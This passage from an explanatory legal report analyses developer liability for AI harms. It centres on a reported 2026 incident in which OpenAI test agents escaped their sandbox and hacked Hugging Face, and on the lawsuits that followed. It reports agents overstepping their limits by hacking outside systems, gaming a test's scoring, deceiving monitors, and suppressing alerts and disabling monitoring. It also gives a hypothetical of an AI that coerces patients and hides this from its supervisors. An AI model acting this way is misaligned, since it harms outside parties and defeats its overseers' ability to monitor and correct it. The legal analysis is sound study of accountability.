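He takes the idea from work by Andrew Selbst and others on abstraction in engineering. Engineers abstract when they specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave out everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, ignores where the water and beans come from. AI developers do something similar when they set a goal and let an algorithm find the rules that best achieve it. They could use decision trees or written rules, which people can read, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate. Agents are autonomous for a similar reason, since developers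 reward success instead of prescribing each step. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices". He thinks it is unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability they accepted in exchange for performance.

Abungu expects some people to object that unpredictability is inherent in such complex systems. He replies that developers could reduce it by thinking more broadly about what they leave out, and that ignoring a known risk is itself a choice. AI companies do spend a lot on research into how their models work, but he thinks they treat it as secondary to performance. Developers also can't defend themselves just by showing that the whole industry builds models this way, because custom does not settle what care requires.

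The argument overstates the alternatives. Nobody knows how to use decision trees to build an agent that can repair software, so in practice a developer chooses between an unpredictable agent and no agent. Abungu comes close to conceding this when he writes that the risks of abstraction are "inseparable from the benefits". There is still a serious argument that whoever profits from a risky technology should pay for the unexpected harm it causes. But that is a familiar argument for strict liability, and Abungu himself notes that many of the reasons for strict liability apply to his position. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, favours strict liability for now. He expects courts to move to negligence standards later, as AI work becomes an ordinary part of society. Under his approach, a developer's failure to predict its agent's behaviour would matter much less in the early years.

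Abungu's actual proposal is quite modest and has three parts:

- Courts should leave the law alone where it already favours claimants, as in Oregon.
- Judges who examine foreseeability closely before finding a duty, as in New York, should instead treat a whole category of harm as foreseeable. It would include any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. (A misaligned agent acts against what people intended.) In states such as Iowa, judges should let policy override the duty only in extraordinary cases, for example where national security is at stake.
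- Juries should go on deciding breach and proximate cause on the detailed facts, so that a careful developer can still win.

In the hospital case, the family would no longer have to convince a judge that someone could have predicted the scheduling error. They would still have to convince a jury that the developer was careless, and the developer could use its evidence about the strange chain of events again to contest proximate cause. Abungu accepts this because he thinks juries treat both sides fairly and that the real obstacle is early dismissal by judges. If he is right, his reform would help most in states like New York. It would change little in California, where *Cabral* already directs judges to assess foreseeability by category.

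He limits the proposal to personal injury, arguing that tort law has long protected people's bodies more than their finances. The proposal would therefore not help Hugging Face.

### Sharing the fault

A generous test of foreseeability does not settle how much each party should pay. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Any developer could foresee that agents will sometimes commit users to things they don't want. In Yao's view, this general foreseeability helps establish that the developer owed a duty, but it does not show how to divide the fault between the developer and a user who left the agent to negotiate overnight.

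Yao would look at how the person and the agent worked together. The person may control every step and use the AI purely as a tool, or the two may plan jointly. The agent may also drift, changing its intermediate goals or taking new actions without checking with anyone. Courts could use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. This approach is most useful when the developer and the user are different parties. OpenAI had both trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and set their tasks, so no separate user could share the blame.

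Choi argues that courts should examine the conduct of the people who built the system more than the system itself. This approach fits the July breach better, because the important evidence concerns what OpenAI's staff saw and decided. It would help less with Heyneman's case, where the user's instructions also matter.

### The English approach

English law has no equivalent of section 1714.46, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has reached much the same position from existing principles. It published its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind courts, but lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to be highly influential.

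The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm that AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" favour the broader description, but a judge would still have to decide what counts as a kind.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce is more lenient towards developers when a criminal misuses their AI. A knife manufacturer is generally not liable for a stabbing, because the attacker's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An autonomous agent's act also resembles a human decision, but if it broke the chain, there might be nobody to hold responsible. The Taskforce also considers the makers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. That would not help OpenAI much, because OpenAI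 itself had put its models to a specific and dangerous use. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, a law firm's comment on the breach, concludes that judges are unlikely to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse and will look at duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care.

### The breach described broadly and narrowly

Hugging Face's lawyers could describe the breach simply as an agent under test attacking an outside system. OpenAI's lawyers would recount the exact sequence of events, from the impossible tasks and the message boards to the search for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. It is hard to believe that anyone predicted that whole sequence.

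There is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the general danger. It had built a sandbox to isolate its agents, so it must have considered what they might do outside it. It also blocked dangerous cybersecurity work in its public products. By 7 July, its staff had seen agents get onto the internet and take over the package service.

OpenAI could answer that in May and June the agents had misused one of its own services, which is less serious than attacking another company. But the agents were taking a hacking test when they exploited a flaw that OpenAI never meant them to touch, and a reasonable person would have worried that they might do the same to someone else's computers. Hugging Face was also a more likely victim than most companies. It hosted datasets connected with this sort of test, so agents looking for clues about the scoring had a reason to search there.

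OpenAI called the attack unprecedented. This is relevant because people find it harder to foresee what has never happened, but the first accident of its kind can still be foreseeable if there were warnings. A similar dispute arose over the tsunami forecasts at Fukushima. Foreseeability also depends on when OpenAI made the decision at issue. If Hugging Face complained only about how OpenAI had set up its systems before May, OpenAI could say with some justification that it had not yet seen agents organise themselves in this way. It could not say that about its decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

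Jurors would probably settle on a description between the two: agents that were good at hacking and had recently escaped their sandbox did so again and hacked somebody. This includes what OpenAI knew and omits details it could have learned only afterwards. On that description the harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI would do better to rely on the economic loss rule. A developer that runs similar tests today would have an even weaker argument that the harm was unforeseeable, because it has the July breach as a warning.

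## The lawsuits brought against OpenAI, and what they plead instead of negligence

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim over the July breach, but it chose not to sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the breach in September 2026, and California's attorney general followed in November, but neither pleaded negligence. Florida's attorney general did plead negligence in a suit against OpenAI, but he filed it in June, before the breach, and it mainly concerns the chatbot ChatGPT.

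### Hugging Face's decision

A week after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, Clem Delangue asked the company for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people developing cybersecurity tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He presented the attack as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure. A lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over many of those records, though not necessarily to publish them. It would not have provided computing power for other people, because damages compensate the claimant's own loss.

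Some security researchers disagreed with Delangue and blamed human error, namely a badly isolated test environment. Their account would help a negligence claimant much more than Delangue's phrase "an unprecedented event", which is close to what OpenAI's own lawyers would tell a jury.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that his group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes him attributing that inaction to "structural reasons". These probably include that OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and that in a lawsuit its lawyers could demand documents about Hugging Face's own security failings. The economic loss rule might also bar recovery of much of what Hugging Face spent, which makes a negligence claim less attractive. Hugging Face can still sue, since California generally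 allows three years for claims over property damage.

### LASST v. OpenAI

LASST filed its complaint in San Francisco on 29 September. Constantin reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) that CNBC thought it appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission, or causes someone else's system to be accessed. It also lets the system's owner sue for compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. Hugging Face had to do a lot of checking, so it might recover more under the Act than in negligence.

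LASST owns none of the computers, so it could not use that right. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A claimant can cite a breach of another law, such as the computer crime statute, as the unlawful practice. The claimant must have lost money or property but can obtain only a court order or the return of its own money, and LASST seeks no damages.

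LASST claims staff time as its own loss, alleging that its employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, other nonprofits and the public about the breach. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court excluded time spent preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that a group devoted to AI safety would have given such briefings anyway. LASST would have had almost no chance of recovering for those hours in negligence, because they are a purely financial loss and OpenAI would deny that it owed any duty to a group whose only connection with the breach was its decision to respond.

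LASST avoids these obstacles but has to prove knowledge, because the computer crime statute applies only to someone who acts knowingly. A company can be negligent if it merely should have known of a danger. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Actual knowledge will be hard to prove, because staff connected the agents with Hugging Face only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Wilful blindness normally means that someone suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The decision to let the June test continue is good evidence of carelessness, but it does not show that anyone suspected an attack on another company.

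LASST could try to attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, as courts attribute employees' knowledge to their employers. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. But an AI agent is not an employee, and section 1714.46, which LASST cites, does not attribute an agent's knowledge to its developer.

The unfairness claim may be more useful because it does not require knowledge. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other people bear the cost of its unsafe decisions, and mentions a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. California judges sometimes test unfairness by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness, which is similar to Hand's comparison in *Carroll Towing*. If the judge uses that test, LASST could rely on much of the evidence that Hugging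 Face would have used to prove negligence.

Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction, a binding court order, against OpenAI would change how the whole industry develops its models. LASST wants the judge to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, whether directly or through agents. An accident like the July attack might not break that order, because OpenAI maintains that nobody there intended or knew of the attack. An order to install monitors or isolate tests would be easier to enforce, though a judge would have to decide technical questions. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious public harm.

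LASST can get an injunction only if it shows that the conduct is likely to happen again. Its complaint cites an attack in May on RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and intrusions into Australian government websites. OpenAI accepts that the July breach was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit". The case was two months old at the start of December and probably far from a trial.

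Whitmer is also one of the lawyers behind Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The incidents it lists include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which ABC News attributed to an Anthropic model. This suit also uses the Unfair Competition Law and seeks only an injunction.

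### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a complaint on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Bonta is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

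In a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A negligence lawyer would argue much the same, but California would have difficulty suing in negligence. Hugging Face bore the known repair costs, so the claim for them belongs to Hugging Face. The state could sue over damage to its own computers, but Bonta's case is mainly about a danger to the public, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone does not support a negligence claim.

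Public nuisance law deals with such dangers more directly. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or have clean water. Under California law, it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state does not have to identify a victim who has incurred costs, and a judge can order the defendant to remove the danger before it does more harm. The best-known recent example is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeal court upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use, and the court relied on evidence that they knew it was hazardous.

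OpenAI can reasonably answer that a break-in at one company affects private rights rather than public ones. Bonta will need the other incidents to overcome that argument. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state alleges that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI could also cite courts that refuse to extend nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that public nuisance did not cover the sale of lawful products. That decision does not bind California's courts, and its reasoning fits OpenAI less well because Bonta objects to how the company ran its tests rather than to a product it sold.

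To win the deception claim, Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but he does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that a precaution would have prevented the attack. He contrasts the company's promises about safety with models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive monitors. Boone reports that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI may respond that a general promise to take safety seriously is too vague to mislead anyone. Bonta would have a stronger case with specific statements about how the company contained and monitored its tests.

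The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 or so incidents once, OpenAI would owe about $200,000. But in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic implants because it allowed the state to count individual marketing communications as separate violations. A similar method could produce an enormous penalty for OpenAI because ChatGPT's audience is so large. Hugging Face would receive none of the money, since the penalties go to public funds.

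Besides objecting that the suit singles it out, OpenAI points to its response to the breach. Pusateri told Boone that the company has since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. These changes matter because a judge is less likely to grant an injunction against a danger that has passed. Bonta disputes that the company has been open. He subpoenaed evidence from the company in September and alleges that it returned mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

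A defendant in California has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. If the case goes to trial and produces a finding that OpenAI ran its tests unreasonably, that finding might help Hugging Face prove breach in a suit of its own, because California courts sometimes let a later claimant rely on a finding that the defendant has already contested and lost. A settlement would probably contain no such finding.

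### Florida v. OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and made children dependent on it. Florida has also opened a separate criminal investigation.

Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four allege breaches of the state's consumer protection statute, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict liability, fraud and public nuisance. Lawyers often plead several theories because the claimant needs only one to succeed. If a jury decided that OpenAI had been careful, Florida could still win on strict liability by proving that ChatGPT was defective or lacked adequate warnings.

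The short negligence count alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks, and that deaths in Florida were a foreseeable result. The gross negligence count also alleges that OpenAI ignored precautions its own scientists had recommended. To win on that count, Florida must show that OpenAI consciously disregarded people's safety, and the same evidence could support punitive damages. In the count itself, the state only "reserves the right" to seek punitive damages, but it asks for them in the list of remedies at the end of the complaint.

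Florida can plead negligence more easily than California because its complaint concerns deaths and injuries, to which the economic loss rule does not apply. But the right to sue over a death normally belongs to the victim's family or estate, whereas Uthmeier seeks damages for harm to "the State of Florida and its citizens". He relies on his power to bring ordinary tort claims when the public interest requires it. Even if a judge accepts that he can sue, the judge may ask what the state itself lost. Public spending may be part of the answer, since the nuisance count alleges severe economic costs to the state.

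Altman is a defendant in every count except fraud. A chief executive is liable for torts in which he personally takes part, but not for a company's torts just because he runs it. The complaint therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and released one version, GPT-4o, without sufficient safety review. If Florida proves this, a court could order him to pay damages himself, though companies often insure or reimburse their executives. No engineer is a defendant in any of the three suits.

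On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. He wanted the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that the company was unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He also cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked other companies' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

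The original negligence count does not fit these incidents very well, because it concerns how OpenAI designed, marketed and sold ChatGPT, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model the company never meant to sell. Uthmeier could argue that the incidents show OpenAI is generally unable to control its models. To seek damages for the hacking itself, he would probably have to amend the complaint and identify someone in Florida who was harmed.

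OpenAI disputes Florida's allegations. According to Top Class Actions (2026), it replied to the June complaint by pointing to safeguards for younger users, but did not mention the agents, which became an issue in the case only later. A judge deciding on a temporary injunction normally considers how likely the claimant is to win, but this preliminary view does not settle whether OpenAI was negligent.

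### Suits over chatbot deaths and injuries

Private claimants do plead negligence when a chatbot has allegedly contributed to a death or injury, usually alongside products liability. In the *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier sues over the death of Alice Carrier, alleging negligence and strict liability for ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Watwe, 2026) describes another claimant who combines negligence with claims about design and warnings. In an early ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with negligence and products liability claims against another chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. At that stage the judge had to assume that her allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided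 whether the company had been careless.

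## Professional negligence, strict liability or products liability

Claimants can plead negligence, strict liability and products liability in the same complaint and see which succeeds. Judges and legislators must eventually decide which of the three should govern AI developers. Their choice affects how careful developers are, which projects they attempt, and who pays for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

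### Ordinary employees or professionals

Choi wants negligence to be the default because it makes courts examine what people did. Most other approaches focus on the technology. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates some models according to how much computing power went into training them, and products liability depends on whether the product was defective. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm their work causes.

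Under the standard of "reasonable care", jurors compare the engineers' conduct with that of a competent person doing similar work. Choi suggests that a model builder might need the knowledge of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, while a person who cleans training data might need only that of a school or college graduate. Ignorance of a common technique would not excuse model builders, but they would not have to adopt new research before it was well established in practice.

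This standard works less well when competent people disagree about what good work is. Software engineers have argued for decades about how to write programs properly, and have little evidence that any one approach is safer. The standard may be easier to apply to AI, because a fairly small community uses similar methods. But experts do not agree on how to measure AI risk, according to the US government's framework for managing it.

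Choi therefore thinks that "customary care", the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better. Under this standard, a doctor who follows a recognised minority school of treatment is not negligent, even if most doctors would have treated the patient differently. AI experts would testify about what their industry actually does, which would make its practices public. Courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable.

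A customary care standard is dangerous because it lets the industry set its own standard. Custom was only evidence of reasonable care in *The T.J. Hooper*, but it would decide the case under Choi's alternative. Medicine has many practitioners and a long published record of what works, whereas a few competing companies build the most powerful AI models and publish little about their internal tests. If all of them ran hacking tests without monitors, OpenAI would have met the customary standard in July.

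The status of engineers also affects who buys insurance. If they remain ordinary employees, their employers have good reason to insure against their careless work. Choi warns that companies might try to avoid this by using outside contractors. If engineers become professionals, each would probably need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for AI work when Choi wrote in 2024. They might also need a licence, although he doubts that licensing is essential.

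Treating AI engineers as professionals would do little to help a third party such as Hugging Face. Malpractice claims are an exception to the economic loss rule, but they mainly protect the professional's own clients, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's client. Few engineers could pay a large award, so claimants would still sue the company.

### Levels of care and levels of activity

Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability. A hypothetical example shows what strict liability would change. A company wants to test hacking agents. Without isolation, the test has a 5% chance of causing outsiders a $100 million loss. Isolation costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1%.

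Isolation costs $2 million and reduces the expected loss by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million, so a company that omits it is negligent under the Hand formula. A sensible company would also isolate the test under strict liability, since it would otherwise expect to pay $4 million more in compensation.

The rules differ over who bears the remaining $1 million of expected loss. Because the company has taken reasonable care, it owes nothing under negligence if the accident happens anyway, so the victims bear the loss, whereas under strict liability the company does. Suppose the test is worth only $0.6 million to the company after it has paid for isolation. Under negligence, the company runs the test and gains $0.6 million, while outsiders lose $1 million on average. Under strict liability, it cancels the test because it would expect to lose $0.4 million.

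Economists say that negligence and strict liability can both produce the right level of care, but only strict liability reliably produces the right level of activity. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find a careful driver negligent for choosing the scenic road.

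He nevertheless thinks that strict liability's supporters exaggerate this difference. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that negligence law cannot cover harm from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court could not name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan responds that releasing the model despite that risk can itself be careless. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball had hit a woman in the road, Lord Reid said that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all, though the club won because the risk was tiny. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use.

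On this view, a jury could find the company negligent for running a test worth $0.6 million that imposed an expected loss of $1 million on other people. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but the jurors would need to know how little the test was worth, and the company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its value. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company does the calculation itself before deciding. That advantage matters most for routine decisions that courts rarely examine, such as how many tests to run.

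Weil has broader reasons for wanting strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats AI risk as an externality, a cost that a company imposes on others without paying for it. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because they can estimate the damage from an extra ton, but they cannot easily tax a laboratory's decision to skip a test, because nobody knows how much risk it adds. If an AI system causes harm, however, people can often trace it to the developer, so Weil would make the developer pay then. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) adds that liability can work even if people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because developers will have little to pay if the optimists are right.

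He also expects strict liability to encourage safety research. A negligence rule requires only established precautions, so a developer that has adopted them gains nothing in court by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, the developer saves money whenever it prevents an accident. Choi is less confident, because although strict liability makes companies use what they know about preventing harm, he thinks the rule only penalises them when they don't know how to prevent it at reasonable cost.

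### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts could impose strict liability without new legislation by classifying the development of powerful AI as abnormally dangerous. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, such an activity must be uncommon and create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that training the most powerful models is clearly uncommon, because it takes enormous computing resources, but expects lawyers to argue about how much risk remains after reasonable care.

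In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, applied the doctrine to the July breach. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous. Porcaro cites AI companies' own reports that their models are getting better at breaking into computers while safeguards remain imperfect. He compares this to blasting, which stays risky however careful the crew is. Under his proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it might be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required.

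The breach supports Porcaro's argument less well than he suggests when he calls it a perfect example. He describes a test with few safeguards, and if OpenAI left out affordable ones, it could already be liable in negligence. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is meant for the risk that remains after reasonable care, so an escape from a well isolated and closely monitored test would be much better evidence for his position.

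Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage rather than financial loss or stolen data. Hugging Face would therefore face the same dispute as in negligence over whether altering its servers damaged its property. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine, particularly if a cyberattack led to physical harm, and that state legislatures could adopt the idea.

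The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for legislators who want strict liability. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about training and safety decisions is inside a few companies' laboratories. It also complains that these companies use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Several US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

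Courts may be reluctant to go this far on their own. As Ramakrishnan points out, they have generally refused to hold sellers strictly liable for dangerous goods such as guns, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use them. That reasoning would not have helped OpenAI in July, because it was running the agents itself. Ramakrishnan also objects that AI may soon be too common to qualify for strict liability. As more companies build models that can hack, strict liability could lapse even though each model is as dangerous as before. A legislature could solve that by dropping the requirement that the activity be uncommon, but it would still have to decide which abilities trigger strict liability. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could separate finding flaws in software from attacking a power grid without weighing risks and benefits, as a negligence court already does.

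### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit they create. Suppose the test, which is worth $0.6 million to the company, also reveals security flaws that other companies can repair, and this is worth $1 million to them. The test is now worth $1.6 million in total, against an expected loss of $1 million, so society gains if it goes ahead. Strict liability would still stop it, because the company would bear the full expected loss and gain only $0.6 million.

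The same problem affects how a chatbot answers questions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will use the answer sensibly, but a few may harm themselves with it. If the developer must pay in every such case, it has a strong incentive to make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if it was unreasonable to provide the information.

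Weil would address this with subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether its model should answer medical questions, since the developer would receive the money either way. The government would have to reward particular abilities in particular situations, and he doubts that it could run such a scheme.

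This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a public chatbot does. It is weaker for an internal test, where the company usually keeps more of the benefit and outsiders have not chosen to take part.

### Losses larger than the company

The examples so far assume that the company can pay. If the possible loss were $100 billion instead of $100 million, a company with $20 billion in assets could pay at most $20 billion. It would ignore the other $80 billion if it cared only about its own money. Isolation would still cut the chance of the loss from 5% to 1%.

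| Company's expected payment | If it could pay in full | If it can pay only $20bn |
|---|---|---|
| Without isolation, under either rule | $5bn | $1bn |
| With isolation, under strict liability | $1bn | $0.2bn |
| With isolation, under negligence | $0 | $0 |

Isolation now reduces the expected loss by $4 billion, but under strict liability it saves the company only $0.8 billion. The company would still spend $2 million on isolation, but it would refuse to spend $1.5 billion on a precaution that reduced the expected loss by the same amount. It would also run an isolated test worth $0.3 billion to it, because it would expect to pay only $0.2 billion of the $1 billion expected loss.

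Negligence works slightly better here. A company that takes reasonable care escapes liability, so isolation saves it $1 billion instead of $0.8 billion. Ramakrishnan has a starker example, in which a developer with less than $1 trillion chooses between two ways of releasing a model. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable release would do $5 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability the developer has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Choosing the safer release might help the developer under negligence, because it might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

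The advantage is modest in the $100 billion example, and it depends on the company trusting a jury to recognise that it was careful after an enormous disaster. Ramakrishnan also notes that a company that already expects a ruinous judgment after an accident has little left to lose, and may gamble on a risky new model to earn enough to survive. He concludes that no liability rule is enough for harm on this scale, and that independent people must have legal power to check, before an accident, how developers investigate and reduce risks.

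### Damages for near misses

Weil agrees that compensation cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, but he thinks changes to tort law could solve much of the problem. When a smaller accident reveals that a company risked a catastrophe, he would make the company pay for that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When too few volunteer, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each patient $20 million in punitive damages.

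Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one claimant's share, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the claimant's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The E terms are elasticities, which measure how closely the risk of an injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If those precautions reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for the claimant's injury, and EA is the average for all compensable injuries.

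In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and each patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm. If every injury has the same elasticity, each patient receives 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A patient whose injury had half the average elasticity would receive $10 million. Without the elasticity adjustment, companies might prevent embarrassing small accidents but leave a catastrophe just as likely, a danger Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

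The formula is harder to apply than this example suggests, because CT is an expected amount but Weil proposes to estimate it from the harm the system actually did. These figures differ if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the trial had only a one in ten chance of going wrong. The expected compensable harm was then $1 million rather than $10 million, and the formula gives each patient $200 million, or $20 billion in total. That is the right amount for deterrence, because a company that pays $20 billion one time in ten pays $2 billion on average. But $20 billion would bankrupt many companies, so they could not pay the near miss damages in full, just as they could not pay for the catastrophe. If the jury used the actual harm instead, the company would expect to pay only a tenth of what it should.

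To estimate N, Weil would have experts test whether a model could cause each of several kinds of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. He argues that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that jurors have an advantage over regulators because they have seen the system fail. His formula limits this advantage because N is the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the company made its decision. The accident may therefore help experts choose which catastrophes to examine, but it must not raise the probabilities they assign.

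Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. He would extend punitive damages beyond reckless conduct to ordinary negligence and strict liability, and the patients in his example would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

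Near-miss damages also depend on near misses happening. If a company expects that any serious failure will be either harmless or catastrophic, it will not expect to pay these damages. Weil accepts that the company and its insurer may then take too many risks.

He has a separate proposal for developers that underestimate the danger. They would have to buy liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a more cautious insurer would also judge the risk. To deploy a system, a developer would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough to cover, or persuade investors to provide the money instead.

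Insurance would restore much of the missing deterrence in the $100 billion example. An insurer covering the whole loss would charge at least $1 billion for an isolated test, so the company would cancel a test worth $0.3 billion. A single insurer might not be willing to cover that much, although nuclear operators have partly solved this problem through insurance pools. Weil's requirement would also have to apply to internal testing to cover an accident like the July breach.

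### A presumption for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, but with changes that would help victims. Besides imposing the new duty to guard against crime-like behaviour by agents, he would let claimants take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if they prove that a model clearly malfunctioned. He calls this a behavioural malfunction doctrine.

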